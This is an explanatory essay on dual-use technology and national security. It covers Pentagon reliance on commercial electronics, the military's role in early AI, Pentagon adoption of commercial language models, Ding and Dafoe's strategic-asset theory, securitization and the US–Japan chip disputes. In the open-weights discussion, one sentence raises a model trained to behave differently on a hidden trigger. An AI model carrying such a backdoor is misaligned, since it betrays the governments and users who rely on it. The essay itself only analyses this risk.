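Armies have always bought ordinary civilian goods, such as lorries and boots. During the 1980s and 1990s the US armed forces also came to depend on commercial firms for advanced electronics, where they had once been the most important customer. In electronics, military use of civilian technology (spin-on) gradually overtook civilian use of military technology (spin-off). The change was never complete, since some military technology, such as nuclear submarines, has no civilian market.

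Research spending also shifted from government to business. In 1964 the federal government paid for 67 per cent of all research and development in the United States, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), a brief from NCSES, the government's statistical centre for science. By 2023 the share was an estimated 18 per cent. Over that period federal research spending fell from 1.86 to 0.62 per cent of national income, while business spending rose from 0.86 to 2.56 per cent. Companies have outspent the government every year since 1980. Because the economy grew more than fivefold, the government still spends more than it did in 1964 after inflation. These figures cover all federal research, including medicine and space. In a talk printed in the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997), Paul Kaminski, who ran the Pentagon's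 purchasing in the mid-1990s, said industry began to outspend the Pentagon alone on research in 1965.

Consumer markets also offered higher volume. If a chip costs $100 million to design, the design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip when the armed forces buy 10,000, but only $10 when consumers buy ten million. Chipmakers therefore had good reason to put their best engineers on products that sold in the millions, and they learned to make each chip at lower cost as they produced more.

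Commercial products also changed faster. Kaminski said that a major weapon took about 15 years to acquire, while comparable commercial products changed every three or four. A weapon whose designers chose its electronics at the start could enter service with parts four or five generations old. Managers had previously carried the risk if they chose a commercial chip over one built to a military specification, since they had to show that it could survive extreme heat or damp. The Pentagon responded to the gap by changing its rules so that managers needed a waiver to use the military specification. Kaminski expected the Pentagon to buy commercial components and subsystems, but only rarely whole weapons from a commercial production line. He also warned that potential enemies could buy the same components, so the advantage would go to whichever country adapted them fastest.

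### What happened when the Pentagon tried to steer industry

From the early 1980s the Pentagon also paid firms to develop technologies for both military and commercial use. The political economist Jay Stowsky reviewed the results in *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) and found that military requirements tended to dominate.

The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme began in 1980 and paid for faster chips for weapons. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program followed in 1983. Its managers wanted machine intelligence for uses such as a driverless army vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Stowsky judged both programmes moderately successful at adapting commercial technologies that were already emerging. But the work drifted towards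 purely military products, and some manufacturers built separate production lines for them. The military versions then developed apart from the commercial ones, which defeated the purpose of using commercial industry.

The designers of the Technology Reinvestment Project, which began in 1993, tried to avoid a repeat. Companies had to apply in teams that mixed defence firms with commercial ones, universities or national laboratories. They had to pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. On average, partners put in $1.33 for each dollar from the project. Where private investment had already settled the direction of a technology, officials were supposed to follow that direction. One grant paid for a small generator for hybrid engines, which would make tanks harder to detect with heat sensors and make city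 buses cleaner.

Stowsky thought most of the projects kept to their dual-use aims, but that officials faced a dilemma in defending them. The money came from the defence budget, and critics asked whether firms would have done the work anyway. The easiest reply was to point to features that only soldiers needed. A related programme for flat-panel displays, which officials hoped would create an American rival to Japan's industry, called for screens that worked in desert and Arctic temperatures and came in non-standard sizes. Few commercial customers wanted those. Projects with obvious commercial appeal were harder to defend, and many recipients volunteered that the grant had only sped up an investment they already planned.

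After the 1994 elections, Congress required representatives of the armed services to hold a majority on the panels that chose what to fund. The Pentagon ended the project in 1996 and started a successor aimed more clearly at military needs. Stowsky concluded that a defence programme could produce commercial industries only as by-products. He was writing too early to know which of the project's technologies would sell, so his evidence is stronger on the politics than on the economics. He also thought the government had succeeded most as a buyer, as with integrated circuits, and noted that no civilian agency had promised to buy the hybrid vehicles the Pentagon was helping to develop.

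### Games consoles and hobby drones

In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory finished building a supercomputer in Rome, New York, from 1,760 Sony PlayStation 3 consoles, plus some graphics chips and ordinary servers. The machine, called the Condor Cluster, could do about 500 trillion calculations a second. It cost about $2 million, which the laboratory estimated was 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an equivalent machine made from conventional parts. Researchers wanted it for work such as sharpening radar images and finding patterns in surveillance video.

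Sony, IBM and Toshiba had designed the PlayStation's processor to do many calculations at once, as realistic games require. The consoles were cheap because for several years Sony sold them for less than they cost to make, expecting to recover the loss on games. The Air Force bought the hardware but no games, so other customers in effect subsidized its purchase.

But the laboratory had no say in the product, and its cluster depended on a feature that let owners install Linux, a free operating system. Sony removed that feature in a software update in April 2010, citing security. The laboratory could avoid the update on the consoles it had, but any console sent to Sony for repair came back with the new software and could no longer be used in the cluster.

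Ukraine has relied on consumer technology on a far larger scale since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Soldiers on both sides flew Mavic quadcopters, which the Chinese company DJI makes for photographers, to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. They also fitted explosives to first-person-view drones, which hobbyists race by watching live video through goggles. These drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million of them in 2024.

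Features meant for civilians could endanger soldiers. DJI sold police forces and airports a receiver that picked up a drone's identification signal, which included the pilot's position. In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister complained that Russian troops were using it to find operators, and the next month DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine. Hobby drones also use radio links that are easy to jam. Both armies changed frequencies, and in 2024 they began to fly large numbers of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. By then a military industry had grown out of consumer drones. Ukrainian workshops were designing drones for the battlefield, though many still used Chinese motors and batteries from civilian factories.

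### China's military–civil fusion

China's leaders have tried to create the same exchange through a national policy called military–civil fusion. Much of the country's arms industry is state-owned and had little contact with the private firms that led its consumer electronics industry. The policy is meant to move technology, staff and investment each way between the two, through measures such as shared laboratories, investment funds and easier access for private firms to military contracts. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chair of a new commission to direct it.

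The effectiveness of China's military-civil fusion strategy is disputed. During the first Trump administration, the US State Department described it as a way for the Chinese army to get technology from almost any Chinese company or university, including through their foreign partners. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai replied in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often treated an ambition as an accomplished fact, although the policy still faced serious obstacles inside China. The Chinese state can pressure a reluctant company in ways that American officials cannot, which is a good reason to worry about what a firm might be made to do but is not evidence that a given firm has done it. Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often since about 2022, but they have not abandoned the aim.

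### What the military paid for in early AI

AI began as a research field with both private and military money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on the subject. His co-applicants included Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff. On this basis the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits the private sector with the concept of AI.

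The armed forces also funded early AI research. At the 1956 workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on a program that proved theorems in logic, which many regard as the first successful AI program. They had developed it with the programmer J. C. Shaw almost entirely on Air Force money, through the RAND Corporation. The Navy supported separate work by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron of 1958 learned to classify simple patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Today's neural networks use a much more elaborate version of the same method.

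Military funding grew after ARPA opened its computing office in 1962. Within two years the agency was spending more on computer science than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified AI as a key to better command and control. In practice, ARPA gave a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wide freedom to choose their problems. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Some results spread well beyond AI. McCarthy's programming language LISP reclaimed unused memory automatically, as languages such as Java later did.

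Congress restricted this freedom in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research that lacked a direct connection with a specific military function. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies it as section 203 of that year's defence authorisation law. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA kept pressing researchers for military results and cut its spending on AI in 1973 and 1974. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists those cuts among the field's smaller setbacks, but also counts 1974 to 1980 as the first of two major "winters", or periods of reduced funding and interest. The historian Thomas Haigh disputed that first winter in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, because the number of people working on AI grew steadily through the 1970s. The cuts hurt the laboratories that depended on DARPA, but Haigh's evidence suggests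 that the field as a whole no longer depended on one sponsor.

Speech recognition research had the longest influence on how AI researchers work. From 1971 DARPA paid several laboratories to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon met the target in 1976, but DARPA did not continue the programme. When it returned to the subject in the 1980s, it ran the research as a series of contests. Every team trained its system on the same recordings and then transcribed new ones, and a federal standards agency counted every team's errors the same way. An early contest used spoken questions about naval ships. Sponsors could see from the scores which methods worked, and statistical methods pioneered by IBM soon displaced hand-written rules. AI companies still compare their models on shared tests like these.

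DARPA also used contests to develop driverless vehicles. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and in March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course fastest. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a similar course, and Stanford's entry won $2 million. In 2007, teams raced through mock city streets. Google hired several of the competitors for the self-driving car project it began in 2009. The Army missed the 2015 target by a wide margin, so civilians have so far gained more from the races than soldiers. DARPA's work on the assistant that became Siri dates from the same years.

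### Games, the web and company laboratories

Today's commercial AI owes more to consumer markets. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to identify the object in a photograph. Given five guesses per picture, the network missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It trained for five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers, using the contest's 1.2 million training images, which came from the web. Hinton had moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked American AI's dependence on military money.

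A game has to compute the colour of millions of points on the screen many times a second. Most of the points can be computed independently, so a graphics chip contains many small processors that work at the same time. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can also run at the same time. The chips' designers had games in mind, so this match was an accident.

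At first the chips could do little except graphics, so scientists who wanted to use them had to represent their data as pictures and their calculations as drawing instructions. Researchers at Stanford removed this need with Brook, a programming language they adapted for graphics chips to demonstrate general-purpose programming, according to the Stanford University Graphics Lab's *BrookGPU* page. A programmer wrote one short function, and the chip applied it to every item in a long stream of data. Ian Buck, a student on the project, joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the development of CUDA, which The Next Platform describes as Brook's successor. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and it became the usual way to program the company's chips for scientific work and AI.

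Public money helped to pay for Brook. *Stream Programming Environments* (Hanrahan, 2004), a set of slides by the professor who led the work, lists DARPA and the Department of Energy as funders alongside Sony and the chipmakers ATI, IBM and Nvidia, but does not give amounts. Earlier, DARPA had supported the Stanford research of around 1980 that produced an influential graphics chip and led to the company Silicon Graphics. In 2010 it also signed a contract with a team led by Nvidia to design chips for much faster supercomputers, according to Computer Graphics World's *U.S. Department of Defense Contracts Nvidia to Lead a Team*, but CUDA was already three years old by then. Military money therefore helped make graphics chips programmable for other purposes, but it did not pay for the chips themselves. Hanrahan and Buck both named games as the force behind the chips' development, and Hanrahan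 observed that a powerful parallel computer worth $50 was already shipping inside every PC.

Companies then took over most of the expensive research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, which they had developed for translation. Most language models are based on this design. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from public web pages. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and consumers and businesses were its first large group of users.

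AI as a whole therefore gets a mixed result on the four tests. Military sponsors did not conceive the field, but they supported some of its earliest ideas and were its main funders in American universities for about three decades. The companies that built commercial language models benefited from the trained researchers and shared benchmarks of that period. But they paid to develop the models, sold them first to civilians and designed them without military requirements.

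### How the armed forces adopted commercial AI

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply commercial image recognition to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. The software marked objects such as vehicles for people to check. Google was an early contractor until thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Other companies continued the work, and the data-analysis firm Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

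Within seven years of Google's withdrawal, most of the leading AI companies had changed their rules on military work. The withdrawal had seemed to show that they would avoid working with the armed forces.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Decided not to renew its Maven contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons |
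| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allowed selected government agencies uses that its policy otherwise ruled out, such as analysing foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened Llama, its family of models that anyone can download, to US defence agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledge on weapons |

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's award had come a month before the other three. The companies were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for military work. The office called its policy "commercial-first". Together the four awards could reach $800 million, a large sum for software that the Pentagon had not paid to invent. But American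 companies were by then investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so their plans did not depend on these contracts the way early chipmakers' plans had depended on Minuteman.

The Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, made its dependence on commercial models explicit in an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when buying. Such a deadline would make no sense for a weapons programme that takes 15 years. A new board could waive internal rules that slowed adoption, except those set by law. Contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use", a requirement at the centre of a dispute with Anthropic over usage limits. Hegseth also wrote that "the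 risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not do what people intend. The strategy covered seven priority projects, ranging from a competitive scheme for testing new ways of fighting with and against AI to office software.

The office software is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the Pentagon's three million staff and contractors access to commercial models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived at the end of August 2026. All three handle sensitive but unclassified work such as planning documents and logistics. Hegseth told staff to use AI every day, in a message quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In *Bringing ChatGPT to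 GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI justified joining by arguing that people responsible for defending the country should have access to its tools.

Official figures show that the platform grew quickly at first and then more slowly. It had more than one million users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. CDAO (2026) put the number at over 1.6 million in June, and James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put it at 1.7 million in September. These totals include anyone who has tried the platform. Mazol estimated that about half a million people, or one in six staff, used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure, which another senior official gave in the same week. The two figures cannot both count individual people, because one week's users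 cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's figure is safer because it fits the earlier totals.

Usage is also weak evidence of results. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was still unclear whether the work people produced with these tools was any good. The CDAO claimed that AI had cut many tasks from months to days but published no measurements with that claim.

Before GenAI.mil, Pentagon staff relied partly on what Mazol called "homebrew" models, some of them from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had built the PlayStation cluster. Commercial models have largely replaced them, and Mazol said the Pentagon planned to extend the commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks. Companies everywhere were adding AI to their products, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference in September that neither the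 Pentagon nor industry had enough computing power. He wanted staff to use smaller models where those would do.

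## What turns a civilian technology into a national-security matter?

A civilian technology can become a national-security matter without a military origin. Commercial AI did, although the armed forces had not funded most of it or bought it first. Oil lit homes long before navies burned it, yet governments in the twentieth century fought to secure it and to deny it to their enemies. A military origin is not sufficient either, since duct tape and the microwave oven both have military pasts and no government worries that a rival might obtain them. Scholars offer two other explanations, one economic and one political. The economic explanation chiefly concerns who can supply a technology and who gains as it spreads. The political explanation concerns who calls the technology a threat and whether other people believe them.

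### A formula for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of government. They answered with a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to a country's economy or armed forces. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction. For example, a company that buys cheap parts from a single foreign supplier keeps the savings, but the whole country shares the damage if the supplier stops selling. Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to military services, since a navy may neglect a technology that would mostly help the air force. Where firms and services already take such effects into account, leaders have no reason to step in. Nationalization here means how far the effects favour one country over its rivals,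 not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low because discoveries soon benefit patients everywhere.

The factors multiply, so one low score removes strategic status however high the others are. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. An asset that scores 0.9 for importance, 0.1 for externality and 0.9 for nationalization has a product of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.08. One that scores 0.6 on all three has a product of about 0.22. If the factors were added, the first asset would score slightly higher, 1.9 to 1.8.

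Ding and Dafoe use the M240 machine gun as an example of a militarily important asset that doesn't need a national strategy. Infantry platoons and armoured vehicles depend on such guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them. A new brewing technique could also fall short of being a national-security matter. Its first users might gain experience that competitors could not match, but beer has little effect on national power.

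The numbers above are only illustrations, because nobody has a scale for measuring the three factors. Ding and Dafoe describe their theory as a diagnostic aid and say that an asset's status changes with time and with a country's strategy.

### Cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three common kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where early producers gain advantages that keep others out, such as experience or large-scale production. Aircraft engines have been an example since 1945. China's defence firms still trailed the leading makers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite government support, because research costs are high and manufacturers learn slowly. A private investor may not accept decades of losses to catch up, even if the country would benefit.

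The infrastructure logic applies where a technology improves many other activities and its developer captures only part of the gain. In the 1930s the German navy began work on radar but told the air force nothing about it. According to Ding and Dafoe, German radar detected British bombers in the first days of the war, but no fighters took off to intercept them. German radar was at first more advanced, but Britain used radar more effectively because it shared the technology, connecting it to a system that tracked enemy aircraft and directed fighters towards them.

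Dependence on a foreign good becomes a national-security matter when the good has few substitutes and few suppliers. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British naval blockade cut off these imports. Germany kept fighting because its chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air, which also ended its dependence on imported nitrates.

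In the table below, Ding and Dafoe's examples for each logic show what happens when a factor is missing.

| Logic | Important, but with little externality | Important, but rivals share the effects | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, an international fusion-energy experiment | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Genetic engineering since 1980 |
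| Dependency | Wheat | The ozone layer | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

The logics can also conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether British warships should burn oil instead of coal. Oil would give the whole fleet more speed and range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries.

An older approach looked only at military usefulness. In a phrase from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 textbook, goods are "only strategic if they can be used for war" or turned to that purpose. Export controls in many countries still follow this approach. It is simpler to apply, but it would count machine guns as strategic and gives officials little help in identifying which supplies are at risk. In November 1988 Avtex, an American textile company, announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre that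 missile and rocket makers needed, and their stocks would have run out before they could approve a replacement. Officials arranged a deal to keep the plant open. The fibre's military value had never been in doubt, but the Pentagon had no way to measure dependence on a single producer.

### Scoring AI chips and AI models

AI chips are very important because AI companies need them to train and run models, and armed forces use advanced chips in aircraft and radar. Their exact importance depends on a forecast of what more computing power will let an army do.

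Advanced chips are a national-security matter for several reasons. Few companies can afford to make the most advanced ones, and each generation draws on experience with the last. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors. Also, a company that sells chips to a rival's army receives the full price but bears little of the resulting risk to its own country.

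Nationalization is high when a country controls a production step that others cannot replace, but it is hard to judge whether they can replace it. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell to China would exploit Chinese dependence, but it would also cost American firms revenue and could help their European and Japanese competitors. Chips can therefore count as strategic under the formula, but the formula does not determine whether to restrict them, and American chip export rules also depend on a judgement about that trade-off.

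AI models are harder to score. Ding and Dafoe base AI's strategic importance mainly on the infrastructure logic. They expected companies to invest too little because AI could improve many industries, but private investors would capture only some of the gains. American companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes the argument less convincing for the models themselves. It is still plausible for work that brings in less revenue, such as retraining staff or testing models for military use.

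The cumulative logic depends on whether a lead in models lasts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reports that the estimated cost of training OpenAI's largest models rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Costs like these should exclude most competitors, but in January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong reasoning model with a reported training cost under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend. Grogan concludes that heavy spending on training gives no lasting advantage and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have caught up with the best commercial ones. This goes too far, because in December 2026 the best open-weight models were still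 some months behind. Whether such a lead matters to national power is also a judgement.

Nationalization varies most from model to model. If a company keeps its model private, its home government can restrict who uses it. If it publishes the weights, rivals gain almost as much as the home country, as they do from basic science. A published model may still help criminals, but that harm can fall on every country, so a model can be dangerous without being strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense.

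Open weights also affect dependency. Grogan argues that a government holding a model's weights keeps access even if the vendor changes its policy. However, the model's maker could have trained it to behave differently when it encounters a hidden trigger. Ding and Dafoe suggest a possible fourth logic, the "poisoned chalice", for goods that an adversary can tamper with before delivery.

### How general-purpose technologies change armed forces

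In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe examine how general-purpose technologies affect military power. They call the process a general-purpose military transformation and expect its effects to be broad, slow and dependent on civilian industry. Their main evidence comes from electricity.

Electricity improved many military activities a little at a time, which made its effects hard to foresee. The gains came mostly from communications, lighting and the control of guns, not from the army-destroying rays that writers around 1900 imagined. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify his service, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity also helped armies indirectly, because electric motors made possible the mass production that increased the output of weapons. These motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing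 in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919.

The delay came from people as well as equipment. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it part of normal operations, because senior officers feared losing their authority at sea. Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938.

Ding and Dafoe tested the importance of civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers until the First World War cut off the supply. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines.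 The Germans learned the army's marching orders from poorly protected messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any special role for electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new technology with few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any foreign design. This suggests that neither general poverty nor hostility to new inventions was the whole problem, but it is only one comparison, and an imperfect one because Russia's submarines relied on German engines.

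### Is AI following the same timetable?

Ding and Dafoe dated the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and calculated that, if it followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledged that adoption might be getting faster.

The quick early growth of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, suggests that the military's adoption of AI has started faster than its adoption of electricity did. Electrification required generators, wiring and new machines in every ship and fort, whereas staff can reach a language model through computers they already have.

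But the prediction was about military effectiveness, which user numbers do not measure. Ding and Dafoe warned against confusing fast progress in a technology with fast adoption across military tasks. An office that uses a chatbot to draft the same planning documents has changed little, like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor. The evidence counts against a slow start, but without published measurements of results, the predicted delay in the main effects remains untested.

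The pace of electrification may also be a poor guide because AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as writing software to connect old systems. That would shorten the technical part of the delay but help less with officers who see the technology as a threat to their authority.

### Security as something people declare

The economic account leaves out the people who decide what counts as a threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde focus on these people. They argue that an issue becomes a security matter through securitization, the political act of presenting it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. A speaker, usually an official, names something in danger, such as the nation or its economy, and tells an audience that normal politics cannot protect it.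 The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the government can then take steps that would otherwise meet resistance, such as imposing secrecy or stopping a private sale.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe the claim as a speech act, like a bet or a promise, in which "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*). Words alone are not enough, because in Wæver and Buzan's definition, cited in Stritzel (2007), the speech act succeeds by creating a shared understanding between speaker and audience. Later scholars added that officials can turn an issue into a security matter gradually, through routine paperwork and surveillance.

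Some researchers have applied the theory to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats warnings about existential and systemic risks from AI as attempts at securitization. It adds that the theory is better at explaining how AI reached the security agenda than what institutions do afterwards. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) proposes that such claims about artificial general intelligence succeed more easily when the audience has no direct experience to contradict them, and when states are already competing. On this view, officials would find it easier to present a future superhuman system as a threat than to do the same with software that people use at work.

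Ding and Dafoe set out when leaders *should* treat a technology as strategic, while Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory of securitization explains how leaders come to treat it that way. The two accounts conflict only if one expects leaders to apply the security label where the economics justifies it. American reactions to Japanese electronics offer a test, because American firms made nearly the same claim twice and got opposite results.

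### The Japanese threat, 1959 and 1987

Japan sold the United States 1,000 transistors in 1958 and 1.8 million, worth $1.1 million, in 1959, according to Flamm's *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993). American manufacturers asked the government for import quotas on grounds of national security. According to the petition summary reproduced in *A Very Old Semiconductors and National Security Trade Dispute* (2024), their trade association warned that the country would lose skilled workers and research because of imports, and tied the issue to "the challenge of Soviet Russia".

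A Pentagon agency found that American factories could meet present and future military demand, and Japan's transistors went mostly into consumer goods such as radios. The government rejected the petition in 1962. (Flamm's text gives 1963, but the news report he cites dates from June 1962.) The same office had already turned down makers of electrical equipment, who had used a similar argument against foreign competitors. Time magazine summarized that ruling as finding that the national-security argument could go too far.

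Both theories can explain this result. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, the imports created no dangerous dependency. Under securitization theory, the officials who mattered did not accept the industry's claim.

The American share of world sales of DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to 75 per cent, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996). American chipmakers had founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977, and its best-known spokesman, Robert Noyce of Intel, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington in the early 1980s. Noyce told a 1979 hearing that "Middle Eastern oil was a bargain until we became dependent upon it" and that the same would be true of cheap Japanese chips. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market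 to foreign chips. The following March, President Reagan judged that Japan had broken the agreement and put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese exports.

The argument over security was most open over Fairchild, the struggling company where Noyce had developed his integrated circuit. In October 1986 Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, agreed to buy it for about $200 million. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the sale as a threat to national security. *The Fairchild Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that 35 to 45 per cent of Fairchild's sales went to defence contractors, but that the company was not the sole supplier to any of them and did not work directly on classified projects. Pentagon officials disagreed about the sale. Stephen Bryen feared losing the whole industry, while Richard Armitage thought Fujitsu would bring in technology that American forces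 could use. One administration official called the security issue "a red herring". Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, before the cabinet could decide, and an American rival bought Fairchild for about half the price. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

A French-controlled company, Schlumberger, had bought Fairchild in 1979 without opposition, so foreign ownership alone does not explain the alarm over Fujitsu's proposed purchase. Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic can explain part of the difference. Fujitsu and Fairchild both sold a fast type of chip to Cray Research, the leading maker of supercomputers, and Fujitsu also built supercomputers. The National Security Agency worried that after a merger Fujitsu could withhold the chips from Cray. Schlumberger, an oil-services firm, had no such motive. But Baldrige and his allies also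 saw the sale as a signal to Japan in the trade dispute, which had little to do with whether American weapons would work.

Japan was not a military rival either. In *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, the Institute of Geoeconomics points out that Japan never had the military ambitions China now has, and that America's military rival in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. The National Research Council's *Maximizing U.S. Interests in Science and Technology Relations with Japan* (1995) listed the supplier government's political relationship with Washington among the factors that affect how risky dependence is. By that measure, an ally such as Japan was a fairly safe source, so the case for alarm rested largely on economic rivalry.

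Flamm thought American alarm about Japanese chipmakers might have helped to create the conduct Americans feared. In the early 1980s Japan's government responded to American complaints by pressing its chipmakers to limit exports. American firms then took the restraint as proof that the Japanese had driven them out and were now raising prices together. Flamm also used a model of chip production to show that makers with steep learning curves will sell below average cost for a time even when nobody is trying to ruin a competitor. But he thought the fear had some basis. From 1988 Japanese producers did co-operate on memory chips, and he calculated that a successful cartel could cost buyers far more than it earned its members.

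In 1989 a commission at MIT called the American chip industry "too fragmented" to withstand Japan. American firms regained the lead within a few years, and Langlois and Steinmueller attribute such shifts to how well each country's firms suited the demand of the time. The recovery makes the predictions of collapse look exaggerated, although the trade agreement may have helped some firms survive.

Securitization better explains why the security argument failed in 1962 and succeeded in 1987, when the industry had better access to officials and resentment of Japan was already high. But the theory can explain almost any outcome after the event, because an accepted claim counts as a success and a rejected one as a failure. It needs a separate reason for an audience to believe the speaker, and the economic facts provide one. Officials could see that American factories had enough capacity in 1962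 and that most memory chips came from Japan by 1987.

Officials applied the label too widely, despite the economic facts. The Commerce Department counted high-technology trade by industry, so its total included cash registers and weighing scales. This method gave the United States a $17 billion deficit for 1985 to 1988, while counting by product gave a $3.5 billion surplus. In 1986 the government declared the whole machine-tool industry vital to defence and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Japan dominated only some specialized machines, such as those for grinding ceramics. For other machines, new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were reducing American dependence on Japan, but the limits held those suppliers back too.

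## What happened when governments restricted computers and encryption?

Export controls keep a country's products and know-how from foreign buyers who might use them for war, whereas the import limits of the 1980s protected American producers from foreign rivals. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States applied export controls to fast computers and encryption (methods of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it). It eventually raised the limits on computers almost a thousandfold and dropped most of the limits on encryption.

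### How an export control works

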